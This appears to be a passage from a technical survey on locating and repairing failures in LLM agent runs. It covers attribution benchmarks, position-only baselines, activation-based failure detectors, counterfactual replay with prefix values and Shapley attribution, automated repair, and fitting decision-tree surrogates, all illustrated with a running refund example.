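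The scoring rule can also hide the difference between a model and a trivial strategy. In Aegis, a third dataset, the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent scores an F1 of 49%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50%. But this strategy names exactly the right set of agents in only 1.5% of runs, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

These findings cast some doubt on tracers trained with inserted faults, though Xu and Gao did not test AgenTracer. Its scores on Who&When come from natural failures, so it must have learned something beyond the marks that inserted faults leave. Some of its labels may also be wrong. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, the builders of Who&When Pro object that AgenTracer regenerates the whole run after inserting a fault, which may also change the steps before the fault. Nobody has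 reported how often that happens.

### How far a rule that reads nothing can get

A judge can also score well because the labels tend to fall at the same point in a run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) measured this with SILENT-Bench, a collection of silent failures. The runs come from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service in which success depends on the final state of the database.

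To label the decisive step, they took the database as it stood after each step of a failed run and applied the correct actions to it, without running the agent again. The decisive step was the first one after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state, meaning the agent had done something irreversible. In the refund run, this is again step 9.

Most of the failures had no decisive step because they were omissions, in which the agent stopped too early, often by handing the customer to a human. This test could verify a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail. For the other failures, Naagarajan and Streif by convention labelled the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step.

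A rule that always names the last step, without reading the transcript, therefore does very well on agents built on Llama 3.1. It was right in 67% of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on airline tasks, and in 88% of the 8-billion-parameter model's failures on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. Some of these runs were trivial, since 14 of the smaller model's 34 airline failures had only one step. The same rule scored only 15% on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, which took irreversible wrong actions in 15 of its 47 failures.

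GPT-4o scored below the rule on all three sets of Llama runs because it tended to pick an early step as the cause. In 32 runs of the larger model with at least six steps, it picked one of the first two steps 18 times. Its errors came partly from misinterpreting what counted as the decisive step. When Naagarajan and Streif instructed another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, to count giving up as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the smaller model's airline runs, just short of the rule's 88%, and from 5% to 31% on the larger model's runs.

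On the 38 failures that had a verified step and could be used to test the rules, the best position-only rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing, which does well because the runs are short. The rule's earlier success had come from the labelling convention, not from a tendency of agents to fail at the last step.

They recommend reporting a method's gain over position:

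L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position-only rule.

The position-only rules always select the first, the middle or the last step. To keep the comparison with the method fair, the researcher picks the best rule on a random half of the runs, scores it on the other half, and repeats this many times.

Naagarajan and Streif also applied this correction to published results on Who&When, including those of three other attribution systems, RAFFLES, CORRECT and CHIEF. In this table, "clear" means the 95% interval for the gain lies above zero.

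| Method | Program-built teams (always first: 15.9%) | Magentic-One (always last: 12.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6%, clear gain | 27.6%, clear gain |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% to 42.9%, clear gain | 20.7%, gain unclear |
| CORRECT | 38.1%, clear gain | 17.2%, gain unclear |
| CHIEF | Not listed | 29.3%, clear gain |
| Best of the original judges | 25.4%, gain unclear | 8.6%, no gain |

Several methods keep an advantage, particularly on the shorter runs. Always naming the second step is a harder rule to beat. It scores 26.0% on the program-built teams, slightly better than the best original judge but far below RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT. CHIEF's advantage is less certain than it looks, because Rafi and colleagues reran it with three models and got only 10% to 17% on the Magentic-One runs.

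A rule that always names the first step for program-built teams and the last step for Magentic-One would be right in about 27 of the 184 runs, or 14.7%. FALAT and DeFA, which the audit did not cover, both score well above that, with DeFA scoring at least 48.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, asked to read the whole log at once, also scored 14.7%, so on this measure it did no better than the rule, which does not involve reading the log.

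The 11% figure depends heavily on the agents and tasks. With the same kind of test, Naagarajan and Streif verified a decisive step in 87% of GPT-4.1's failures on simulated telecom tasks but only 8% of a coding agent's failures. The coding figure rises to 52% if a run counts as beyond repair once the correct patch no longer applies cleanly. They tested only one correct sequence of actions, and another might have repaired some of the damage.

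Many failed runs have more than one step that could have caused the failure. TRAIL is a collection of 148 runs, 118 on information retrieval and 30 on software engineering, in which people marked every error they found. Among the 143 runs that Naagarajan and Streif analysed, 81% contained more than one marked error, with an average of four. GPT-4o never named the exact step Naagarajan and Streif used as the answer, though it came within two steps in 18% of the runs.

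Human labels of the step where a run failed can be tested by correcting that step and letting the agent continue. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) did this for 30 randomly chosen runs from *RootSE*, a benchmark of 102 failed runs by coding agents, and all 30 then succeeded. This supports the labels, but the paper did not correct other steps for comparison, and a correct diagnosis might have rescued the agent at several points. The benchmark also favours failures with a single obvious cause, because the paper started with 500 runs and kept only clearly specified tasks with exactly one failing test.

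These runs average about 50 steps, and much of the text is code returned by tools. Wang and colleagues therefore built a judge, TrajAudit, that starts from the failing test's error message, hides most tool output and retrieves it only when needed. TrajAudit found the step where the run failed in 22 more of the 102 runs than the best alternative did. When the judges had a reference solution, the difference was 11 runs.

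### Detecting a silent failure

Every method so far starts with a run known to have failed. A live shop has no checker, so its engineers first have to find the failed runs. A detector scores each run, giving higher scores to those that look more like failures.

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two successful ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a failed run with a successful one, and the failed run scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

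Naagarajan and Streif compared several detectors on 660 runs by the smaller Llama model, of which only 64 succeeded. Their own detector reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. At each step it takes the list of d activations h at the last token before the model writes its action. It then measures how far they are from the mean μ over successful runs, in units of the standard deviation σ:

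z = √( (1/d) Σᵢ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² ).

The run's score is its highest z at any step. The detector needs only a collection of runs known to have succeeded, with no examples of failures.

| Signal | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.708 to 0.857 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652 to 0.777 |
| Repeated actions or text | 0.670 | 0.592 to 0.750 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.564 to 0.723 |
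| Difference in wording from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.480 to 0.624 |
| A judge (Mistral-Small-24B) | 0.433 | 0.358 to 0.501 |

The activations clearly outperformed transcript length, but their advantage over counting steps is less certain because the two intervals overlap. After an adjustment for transcript length, the AUROC from activations fell to 0.679. It was 0.624 on a set of runs in which no tool had returned an error, which are the hardest to catch.

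In this test, the judge classified 99% of the runs as failures, so Naagarajan and Streif used the probability it gave to that verdict, but this did not rank failed runs above successful ones either. They point out that some τ-bench tasks require no change to the database, so a polite hand-off to a human can be a success or a failure, and the transcript alone doesn't show which. They tried only one judge with one prompt, but Advani tested five judges with five ways of prompting on a newer version of the benchmark, and none exceeded 0.65. A judge that could check the database and the task's requirements would have a much better chance.

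How well a text-based detector works can also depend on who the agent is talking to. In one comparison, the score of a detector based on wording fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different language model played the customer, while the score of one based on activations rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810.

The activation detector needs access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models don't usually give. The developer has to collect successful runs for each domain and rebuild the reference when the agent changes. Most of the evidence also comes from one older model that failed 90% of its tasks, often by giving up, which is easier to detect than a confident wrong answer. The detector might miss the refund run, because the agent also reads a policy page and pays a full refund in many correct runs.

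### What an alarm is worth when failures are rare

The AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose 200 of the shop's 10,000 runs fail, and a detector catches 60% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the good runs:

| | Failed | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 8,820 | 8,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

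Only 120 of the 1,100 alarms are correct, so the precision is 11%. In general, for a failure rate π, a recall r and a false-alarm rate f (the share of good runs that the detector flags),

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

A failure detector's precision falls as failures become rarer, so testing it mostly on failed runs can overstate its precision where failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif combined activations, wording and tool errors into one detector with a recall of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its precision was 98% on a test set in which 87% of the runs had failed. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

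Such a detector is still useful for deciding which runs to read first. The 1,100 flagged runs contain 120 failures, while 1,100 runs chosen at random would contain about 22. A stricter threshold can make the list much shorter while missing only a few more failures. Lowering the combined detector's false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% reduced its recall only from 63% to 58%. At the shop, that would leave about 605 alarms, of which 115 would be correct.

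Automatically refunding customers, penalising an agent or deleting records because of these alarms would be a mistake, since most of the flagged runs went well. The shop also can't treat the unflagged runs as safe, because 80 of them failed.

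## Testing a suspected cause by replaying the run

A judge's diagnosis that step 3 caused the overpayment is based only on the transcript. An engineer can test it by restoring the run to the point just before step 3 and letting the agent continue from there several times. If the agent now usually refunds $120, the choice at step 3 mattered. If it still refunds $240 whichever page it opens, something else caused the overpayment.

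### The procedure

The test has four stages:

1. Restore the run from its record to the point just before the suspected step. This includes the text the model received and the data its tools use, such as the order and the help pages.
2. Resample or replace the action. Resampling means letting the model choose again from the same input. Replacing means supplying a different action, such as opening page 340.
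3. Let the same agent continue to the end several times, with only the steps it had left, and score each result with the checker.
4. Run a control: restore the same point, keep the recorded action, and let the agent continue equally often.

The control is necessary because agents sometimes recover without help. If 6 of 10 continuations succeed after the engineer makes the agent open page 340, and 5 of 10 succeed after it opens page 112, the correction probably had little effect.

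An engineer has to compare success rates over many continuations, rather than one altered run with the original, because the two runs soon have little in common. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the action a web agent had chosen and let the agent continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and only about half of the words found on either run's page appeared on both.

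Testing a single decision takes less compute. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before the decision fixed, edits only what the model receives at that point, and compares the resulting sampled actions. For the refund, an engineer could swap the order of the two search results and sample step 3 twenty times with each order, which takes 40 model calls and no tool calls. If the agent opens page 112 in 16 of 20 samples when it is listed first and in 3 of 20 when it is listed second, the order affects the choice. This test can't show how often the refund would then be correct.

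The edit can also change who appears to have supplied a piece of information. *The Self-Correction Illusion*, cited by *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the identical text as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An engineer could test whether the refund agent would question the 60-day rule if a customer had quoted it.

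### Checking the restored state

A restored state can look identical to the original and still behave differently. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* reports a test on 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script replaced the model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the random number generator's current position, which determined when a tool would fail. Saving and restoring that position removed all the differences.

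Comparing only the restored copies would have missed the problem, and so would checking only the final results, because these were the same in all 24 cases. A better check is to continue a restored run without any edit, using the recorded actions, and compare it with the original.

How strict that comparison should be depends on what the engineer wants to learn. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. Under the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches under the declared settings were only in the printed expiry times of login tokens. When the comparison left out printed text, 66 runs matched under the declared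 settings and 70 with the resets.

Even the strict comparison can miss differences that affect a replay. Two restored copies of one run passed every check, but one had used 20 different login tokens and the other the same token throughout. When Liu and Lu ran the same short program on both, it changed a playlist in one copy and got an authentication error in the other. A correction that involved logging in could therefore seem to work or fail because of how the run was restored.

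### Prefix values

Write hₜ for the history after t steps. The prefix value V(hₜ) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from there with its remaining steps. V(h₀) is its ordinary success rate on the task, and a failed run ends with a value of 0. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the drop at step t and its share of the responsibility as

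Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ) and ρₜ = Δₜ / V(h₀).

The shares in a failed run add up to 100%. A step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share.

Suppose the refund agent starts with a value of 0.60 and loses nothing in its first two steps:

| Point in the run | Prefix value | Drop since the row above | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 2 | 0.60 | – | – |
| After step 3 (opens the old policy) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 75% |
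| After step 8 (finishes its checks) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 8% |
| After step 9 (pays $240) | 0 | 0.10 | 17% |

Shen and colleagues define the decisive step as the one with the largest drop, which here is step 3. Under the reachability definition it is step 9, but the prefix values show that the agent was already unlikely to pay the right amount by then.

An engineer has to estimate these values from a limited number of continuations. If 5 of 8 succeed from the end of step 2, the estimate is 0.63, but its 95% interval runs from 0.31 to 0.86. If 1 of 8 succeeds from the end of step 3, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.47, which overlaps the first. With 32 continuations at each point, 19 and 5 successes would give intervals of 0.42 to 0.74 and 0.07 to 0.32, which do not overlap. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many continuations.

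Shen and colleagues also look for a point of no return, the earliest step from which the prefix value stays below 0.15 with 95% confidence. They require 24 continuations without a success, since eight failures in a row would still be compatible with a value of 0.25. After step 8 of the refund run, there is only about an 8% chance that all 24 continuations would fail, so they would usually put the point of no return at step 9.

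A drop compares the agent's action with what the same agent would usually do, so it can miss a habitual mistake. Suppose the refund comes out right 90% of the time after page 340 and 15% of the time after page 112. An agent that opens page 112 in 40% of attempts has a value before step 3 of

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.60,

as in the table. An agent that opens page 112 in 98% of attempts has a value of only 0.165. When it opens that page, the drop is less than 0.02, so step 3 looks harmless even though the mistake is the same. Replacing the action exposes the mistake in both agents, because making either of them open page 340 raises its chance of success from 0.15 to 0.90. Resampling is good at finding unlucky choices, but an engineer who suspects a bad habit needs to replace the action.

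### Measured values for 47 failed runs

Shen and colleagues measured prefix values for a coding agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. They first ran the agent eight times on each of 150 software-repair tasks, and it passed 68% of the time. Most tasks were uninformative because the agent nearly always passed or nearly always failed them, so the failed runs used in the study came from the 21 tasks it passed between two and six times.

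To restore a run, they re-executed its commands in a fresh container and compared every output and changed file with the record. They could not rebuild about a quarter of the runs exactly, so they dropped those and added replacements where possible, which left 47 failed runs. For each one, they first tried 8 continuations at regular intervals, then searched between the points where the value fell most. Finally, they aimed for 32 continuations on either side of the largest drop. Each run took 331 continuations on average.

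Four language models also read the transcripts and marked the earliest mistake, following instructions that Rahman and colleagues developed. They gave 162 labels and answered "no mistake" 26 times.

| Where the label fell | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 67 |
| On the decisive step | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |

The agent's measured chance of success did not fall at 107 of the 162 labels (66%). A human annotator labelled some of the same runs, and the measured chance did not fall at 5 of the 10 labels that could be tested. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

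The judges may still have identified real mistakes. They looked for wrong decisions, and a wrong decision that the agent makes habitually causes only a small drop in value. So does a mistake made once the run is almost certain to fail. Some real drops may also have been too small to detect, because most labels were tested with 16 continuations on each side. If the true value fell from 0.40 to 0.30, such a test would find no drop about a third of the time.

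The largest drops tended to come early, typically about 28% of the way through a run. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. On one task involving the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong class. Nine of the 32 continuations started before that search succeeded, compared with none of the 32 started after it. But in 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half or more of the loss.

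Developers can use measured prefix values to help decide when to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting once a fresh attempt was clearly more likely to succeed would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the judges' labels would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the judges would also interrupt successful runs. The researchers then made 240 real restarts, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued.

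The gain to 57% is probably more than a developer could get in practice. Finding the restart points took hundreds of continuations per run, which is far more computation than trying again. The calculation also assumes that the method never restarts a run that was going to succeed.

The exact decisive steps are uncertain too. Only 13 of the 47 runs had at least 32 continuations at both ends of the decisive interval. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the right step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The figure of 7 labels out of 162 therefore reflects measurement errors as well as the judges' errors. The 66% figure is more reliable because it doesn't require finding the decisive step. The figure was similar, at 63%, for a weaker agent with 60 failed runs.

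### Resampling and shared responsibility

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents a program that can make five kinds of change to a run:

| Change | Example from the refund run |
|---|---|
| Resample an action | Let the model choose a page again at step 3 |
| Replace an action | Open page 340 at step 3 |
| Replace an observation | List the newer policy first in the search results |
| Edit the history | Add "use the newest policy" to the instructions |
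| Change the model | Let another model take over from step 3 |

The program's contrastive estimator tests one step at a time. It keeps the earlier actions, resamples that step, lets the agent finish, and repeats this several times. It then compares the failure rate with the recorded outcome and calculates a confidence interval for the difference.

Resampling an early step also resamples all the later ones. The refund agent correctly looks up the order at step 1. If an engineer resamples that step, the agent also has to choose a policy page again at step 3, and 60% of the continuations succeed. Resampling step 3 directly gives the same success rate, so the two steps appear equally important even though only step 3 contains the mistake.

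Shah deals with this by blaming the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically clear effect. The step blamed can then depend on the number of continuations. With 20 continuations per step, the refund agent would typically succeed 12 times after resampling step 3 but only twice after resampling step 9. Two successes are too few for a clear effect, so the rule would select step 3. With 50 continuations, 5 successes at step 9 would be enough for the rule to select step 9.

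Taking differences between neighbouring steps avoids this problem. On a failed run, the success rate after resampling step k estimates V(hₖ₋₁). If resampling steps 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.60 each time and resampling step 4 gives 0.15, the loss must have happened at step 3.

Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. For example, it might overpay only if it adopts the old policy and also skips a final check. Shah divides the responsibility between such steps with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a total among the players who produced it together. The program measures the failure rate when the steps in a set S keep their recorded actions and the agent chooses its actions again at every other step. It adds steps to S one at a time, in many random orders, and records how much each addition raises the failure rate. A step's Shapley value is its average increase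 across these orders.

For example, suppose each of two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3, and the run fails only if both do:

| Steps kept as recorded | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| One of them | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

A step that goes into S first adds 0.21, and one that goes in second adds 0.70. Each step's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.455, and the two values add up to the full increase of 0.91. Resampling one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 for the earlier step (because the later one changes too) and 0.70 for the later one, a total of 1.61. In a simulated test with an expected total of 0.91, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about 0 for a third step that didn't.

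Shapley values can still divide responsibility in a way that is unhelpful for repairs. In the refund run, keeping the $240 payment at step 9 guarantees failure whichever page the agent opened. Ignoring the small loss at steps 4 to 8, Shapley values assign about 63% of the responsibility to step 9 and about 38% to step 3, while prefix values assign most of it to step 3. Both calculations are correct, but the Shapley calculation also includes runs in which the agent reads the current policy and then pays $240 anyway. An engineer deciding what to repair will probably find the prefix values more natural.

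Shah checked both estimators only on simulated runs with known causes. Those tests show that the calculations work when their assumptions hold, but don't show how accurate the estimators are on long runs with real tools. Computing Shapley values also takes many runs, such as 1,200 for an 11-step trajectory with 20 random orders and 5 runs for each set.

### Repairing a run with one action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to compare how well models diagnose failed agent runs. The agents handle tasks such as late-delivery compensation and product recalls in the simulated back office of an online shop. A diagnosing model receives the transcript of a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The program restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement, and runs the original agent from there five times.

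The control is a paired placebo, in which the program replays the agent's original action at the same step and again lets the agent continue five times. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo. The diagnosing model can't pass the agent a plan, because the program discards or shortens any free text.

When the program picked a random step and replayed the original action as a placebo, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. This is probably because many restarts came before the agent's mistake and gave it another chance to avoid it. A benchmark without a placebo would credit the diagnosing model with these successes.

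In one run, the agent sent an incomplete email about compensation at step 43. Several models replaced the email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the placebo, so its correction seems to have made success less likely.

Across 62 failed runs, the 13 models tested raised the success rate by 32 to 51 percentage points. No two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Always choosing the last step did well against some human labels but badly in this test. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points when it had to intervene at the last step.

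A correction can succeed without addressing the original cause. Canale and Soulis would give credit for correcting the refund run at either step 3 or step 9, but changing the amount at step 9 would leave the agent just as likely to use an outdated policy for the next customer.

The researchers also tested whether models that diagnose failures well can prevent them. Five models supervised 87 recorded runs, 62 that had failed and 25 that had succeeded. The supervisor followed each run up to the next irreversible action, such as a refund, and could either let the action proceed or replace it. It could intervene only once and was not told whether the run had failed.

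| Model | Improvement after the fact, in points | Improvement when supervising live, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

These figures cover the same 62 failed runs. Only GPT-6.1 Sol's two scores differ clearly. It tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions made the agent read something. The agent could still make its original mistake after reading. The other supervisors more often corrected the risky action itself. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model that the researchers tested only as a supervisor, scored 43.5 points.

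One clear gap among four models is a good reason to test a supervisor on live decisions before relying on it, but it doesn't show that diagnosis and supervision are generally separate skills. All the runs also came from one simulated shop, where unnecessary interventions did almost no harm. In a real shop, they could delay customers' refunds.

### Telling a repair from a lucky rerun

Several programs use replay to repair failures automatically, and their success rates are hard to compare because they control for luck to different degrees.

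*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests suspected causes of failure in teams of agents that make a plan, try it, and make another if it fails. It splits a failed run at each new plan and proposes a cause of failure for each part. It then edits the plan or an instruction to one of the agents and runs the team from that point three times. On web and research tasks, 18% to 28% of these new runs succeeded, and on maths problems 49% did.

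The program also classifies a proposed cause as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the team carries out the edit in at least two runs but makes little progress. In one case, the program had attributed the failure to an agent not finding a file, but the agent had already opened that file. The agent opened it again as instructed and the team still failed, so the program classified that cause as refuted.

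Between 29% and 67% of the proposals were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the edit. One agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but could only scroll a little at a time. An inconclusive test can therefore reveal a missing tool. When Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the program repaired three cases that had been inconclusive.

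Some validated proposals may have succeeded by luck. If a team has a 20% chance of recovering without any edit, at least two of three runs will succeed about 10% of the time. The researchers compared their program with two methods that criticise the final answer, and neither method repaired any of 26 failures. That comparison doesn't measure how often the team would have succeeded by continuing from the same point without an edit.

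*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries three replacements for each step of a failed run and counts the step as responsible for the failure if any of them leads to success. This makes false positives likely. A step whose replacements each have a 20% chance of succeeding by luck would count as responsible 49% of the time. The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (43%). But 354 of those repairs come from three of the four benchmarks, where a language model predicted what would happen after a replacement and the agent was not rerun.

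On the remaining benchmark, a set of short programming problems, Bonagiri and colleagues ran the corrected programs. Their method repaired 41% of the failures. Asking the model to criticise and rewrite its answer repaired 80%, though with larger edits. Rewriting was better for an engineer who only wants a working program, but their method's smaller edits are more useful for finding the faulty step, provided someone then runs them against a control.

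*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared targeted repairs with plain reruns on 536 failed web tasks. Its program, SymTrace, looks for symptoms such as repeated actions or a conflict between a plan and its result. It uses recorded responses to rebuild the run up to the suspicious step, adds an instruction suited to the symptom, and lets the agents continue.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
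|---|---|---|
| Targeted intervention at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.2% |
| Full rerun without guidance | up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Rerun after the agents reflect on the failure | up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Rerun with a critic's advice | up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Intervention at a random step, without the symptom evidence | 1 | 3.7% |

The targeted method had fewer attempts than the full reruns but repaired nearly three times as many failures, so luck can't explain most of its advantage. It is less clear whether the choice of step or the added instruction helped more, because the random interventions had neither.

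A rerun may succeed even if the fault hasn't been fixed. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the web pages they retrieved didn't contain the figures. On a full rerun, their answer was 30%, with an acknowledgement that it relied on general weather patterns. It passed the test even though the retrieval problem remained.

### Turning a diagnosis into a regression test

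After an engineer fixes a cause, a regression test can check that later changes don't bring the failure back. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) builds such tests from recorded incidents. Its method, cut-point replay, reuses some recorded results and runs the rest of the program with its current code.

Suppose the shop changes its refund tool so that it rejects payments above the limit in the current policy. The test would work as follows:

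1. Take the model's recorded request for a $240 refund.
2. Pass it to the new refund tool, connected to a test database.
3. Check that the tool rejects the request and that no payment appears in the database.

The old tool fails this test and the new one passes. If the test also took the tool's result from the record, it would always get "success" and never run the new code.

Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents, including a refund whose amount came from an order number. In all six, the faulty code failed the test and the repaired code passed. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than". Their tests detected 51 of the changes, including every one that let the recorded unsafe action through. Tests that took every result from the record detected none. Another 110 changes did not affect the tool's behaviour on the recorded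 input, so no test based on that input could have found them. The shop would need to add other cases, such as an order returned after exactly 30 days.

This is evidence that the method works on simple examples, but the model calls were simulated and the same people wrote the incidents, repairs and tests. Cut-point replay is best suited to changes in ordinary code. If the shop changes the prompt, replaying the recorded model response no longer tests the change, because the model might respond differently to the new prompt.

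To test a new prompt, the engineer therefore has to sample the model again. The engineer could give the model its saved input from step 3, with the new instruction added, and count how often it opens page 340. If the model still opened the old page 3% of the time, the engineer would need about 100 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

The tests should include cases that the agent already handled correctly. Otherwise, a prompt that made the agent refund half the price to everyone would pass, even though customers who return goods within 30 days may be owed more. These cases should be run several times too. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. A single new failure after a change is therefore weak evidence that the change caused it.

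### When a run can't be replayed

Irreversible tools are the most obvious obstacle to replaying a run, because they have to act on a copy of the shop's systems, and the copy may leave out something important, such as a bank's fraud check. Replies from people are even harder to reproduce, because a supplier's recorded answer fits only the question the agent originally asked.

Websites cause similar problems because their content changes and they limit automated visits. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia's interface answered the original request but rejected the replayed one because of too many requests. Saved pages don't help if a correction sends the agent to pages that weren't saved.

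Replay can also require too much computation. The full procedure used by Shen and colleagues would take more than 15,000 continuations for 47 failures. Canale and Soulis used small models for their agents because a frontier model would have needed 10 to 100 times as much computation. Starting from a judge's diagnosis doesn't save much. In simulations by Shen and colleagues, checking GPT-6.1 Sol's label first lowered the average number of continuations only from 276 to 255, because the label was usually wrong and the search had to start again.

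An engineer who suspects one specific cause needs far fewer continuations. Comparing the recorded action at step 3 with a replacement takes 64, with 32 for each action. If the tools make even that impossible, the engineer can still sample the model's next action from its saved input. This works for irreversible actions such as refunds, because the scaffold doesn't have to execute the sampled call. However, it requires the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

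## Summarising an agent's behaviour as a decision tree or state machine

A replay tests one decision in one run. To get a short, general description of how the agent handles late returns, the shop's engineers can fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the agent's choices. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of decisions on which it picks the same action as the agent.

### Fitting a tree to logged decisions

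A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. To fit one, an engineer turns each logged decision into a row with the agent's action and some features of the situation, such as an item's price. The usual algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), tries every available question and keeps the one that best separates the actions. It then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups until the tree reaches a size limit or more questions no longer help.

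CART can measure separation by Gini impurity, which an earlier section used to separate passing runs from failing ones. With several possible actions, G = 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of rows with action k. Suppose the shop has logged 1,000 decisions about returns made after 30 days, and the agent refunded the full price in 400 of them:

| | Full refund | Other action | Total | Gini impurity |
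|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had opened the current policy | 100 | 400 | 500 | 0.32 |
| Agent had not opened it | 300 | 200 | 500 | 0.48 |
| All decisions | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 0.48 |

The two groups are the same size, so the average impurity after the split is (0.32 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.40, down from 0.48. If no other split gives a lower average, the tree's first split is on whether the agent had opened the current policy. A tree with only this split predicts a full refund when the agent had not opened the policy and another action when it had. These predictions match 700 of the 1,000 decisions, a fidelity of 70%, compared with 60% for always predicting "other action".

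The split shows only an association, so something else could be causing the overpayments. Suppose half of the customers quote the old 60-day rule, and the agent gives 80% of them a full refund, whichever page it has opened, and never gives one to anybody else. If these customers account for 375 of the "not opened" cases and 125 of the "opened" cases, they produce the 300 and 100 full refunds in the table. Opening the current policy would then make no difference. The tree would split first on whether the customer quoted the old rule, because that lowers the impurity to 0.16, but only if the engineer had thought to include it as a feature.

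A replay can show whether the split reflects a cause or only an association. The engineer restores a sample of runs to the point before the agent picks a page. In half of the continuations, the engineer makes the agent open the current policy, and in the other half prevents it from opening that page. If the agent pays full refunds equally often in both halves, the split was only an association.

### DAgger and VIPER

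A tree fitted only to the agent's own runs is unreliable when somebody lets it act. After its first mistake it may reach a situation that the agent never got into, and the training data contain no example of how to recover. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), a method from 2011, fills this gap:

1. The original policy acts for some runs, and the program records each situation with the action taken.
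2. CART or a similar algorithm fits a tree to the records.
3. The tree acts, and the program records the situations it gets into.
4. The original policy relabels these situations. For each one, the program looks up the action that the original would have taken there.
5. The program adds the new rows to the old ones, fits another tree and goes back to step 3.

DAgger treats all disagreements between the tree and the original policy as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) show why this is a mistake in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. In their example, a policy that disagrees with the original in a single situation earns no reward, while another that disagrees almost everywhere earns nearly the full reward.

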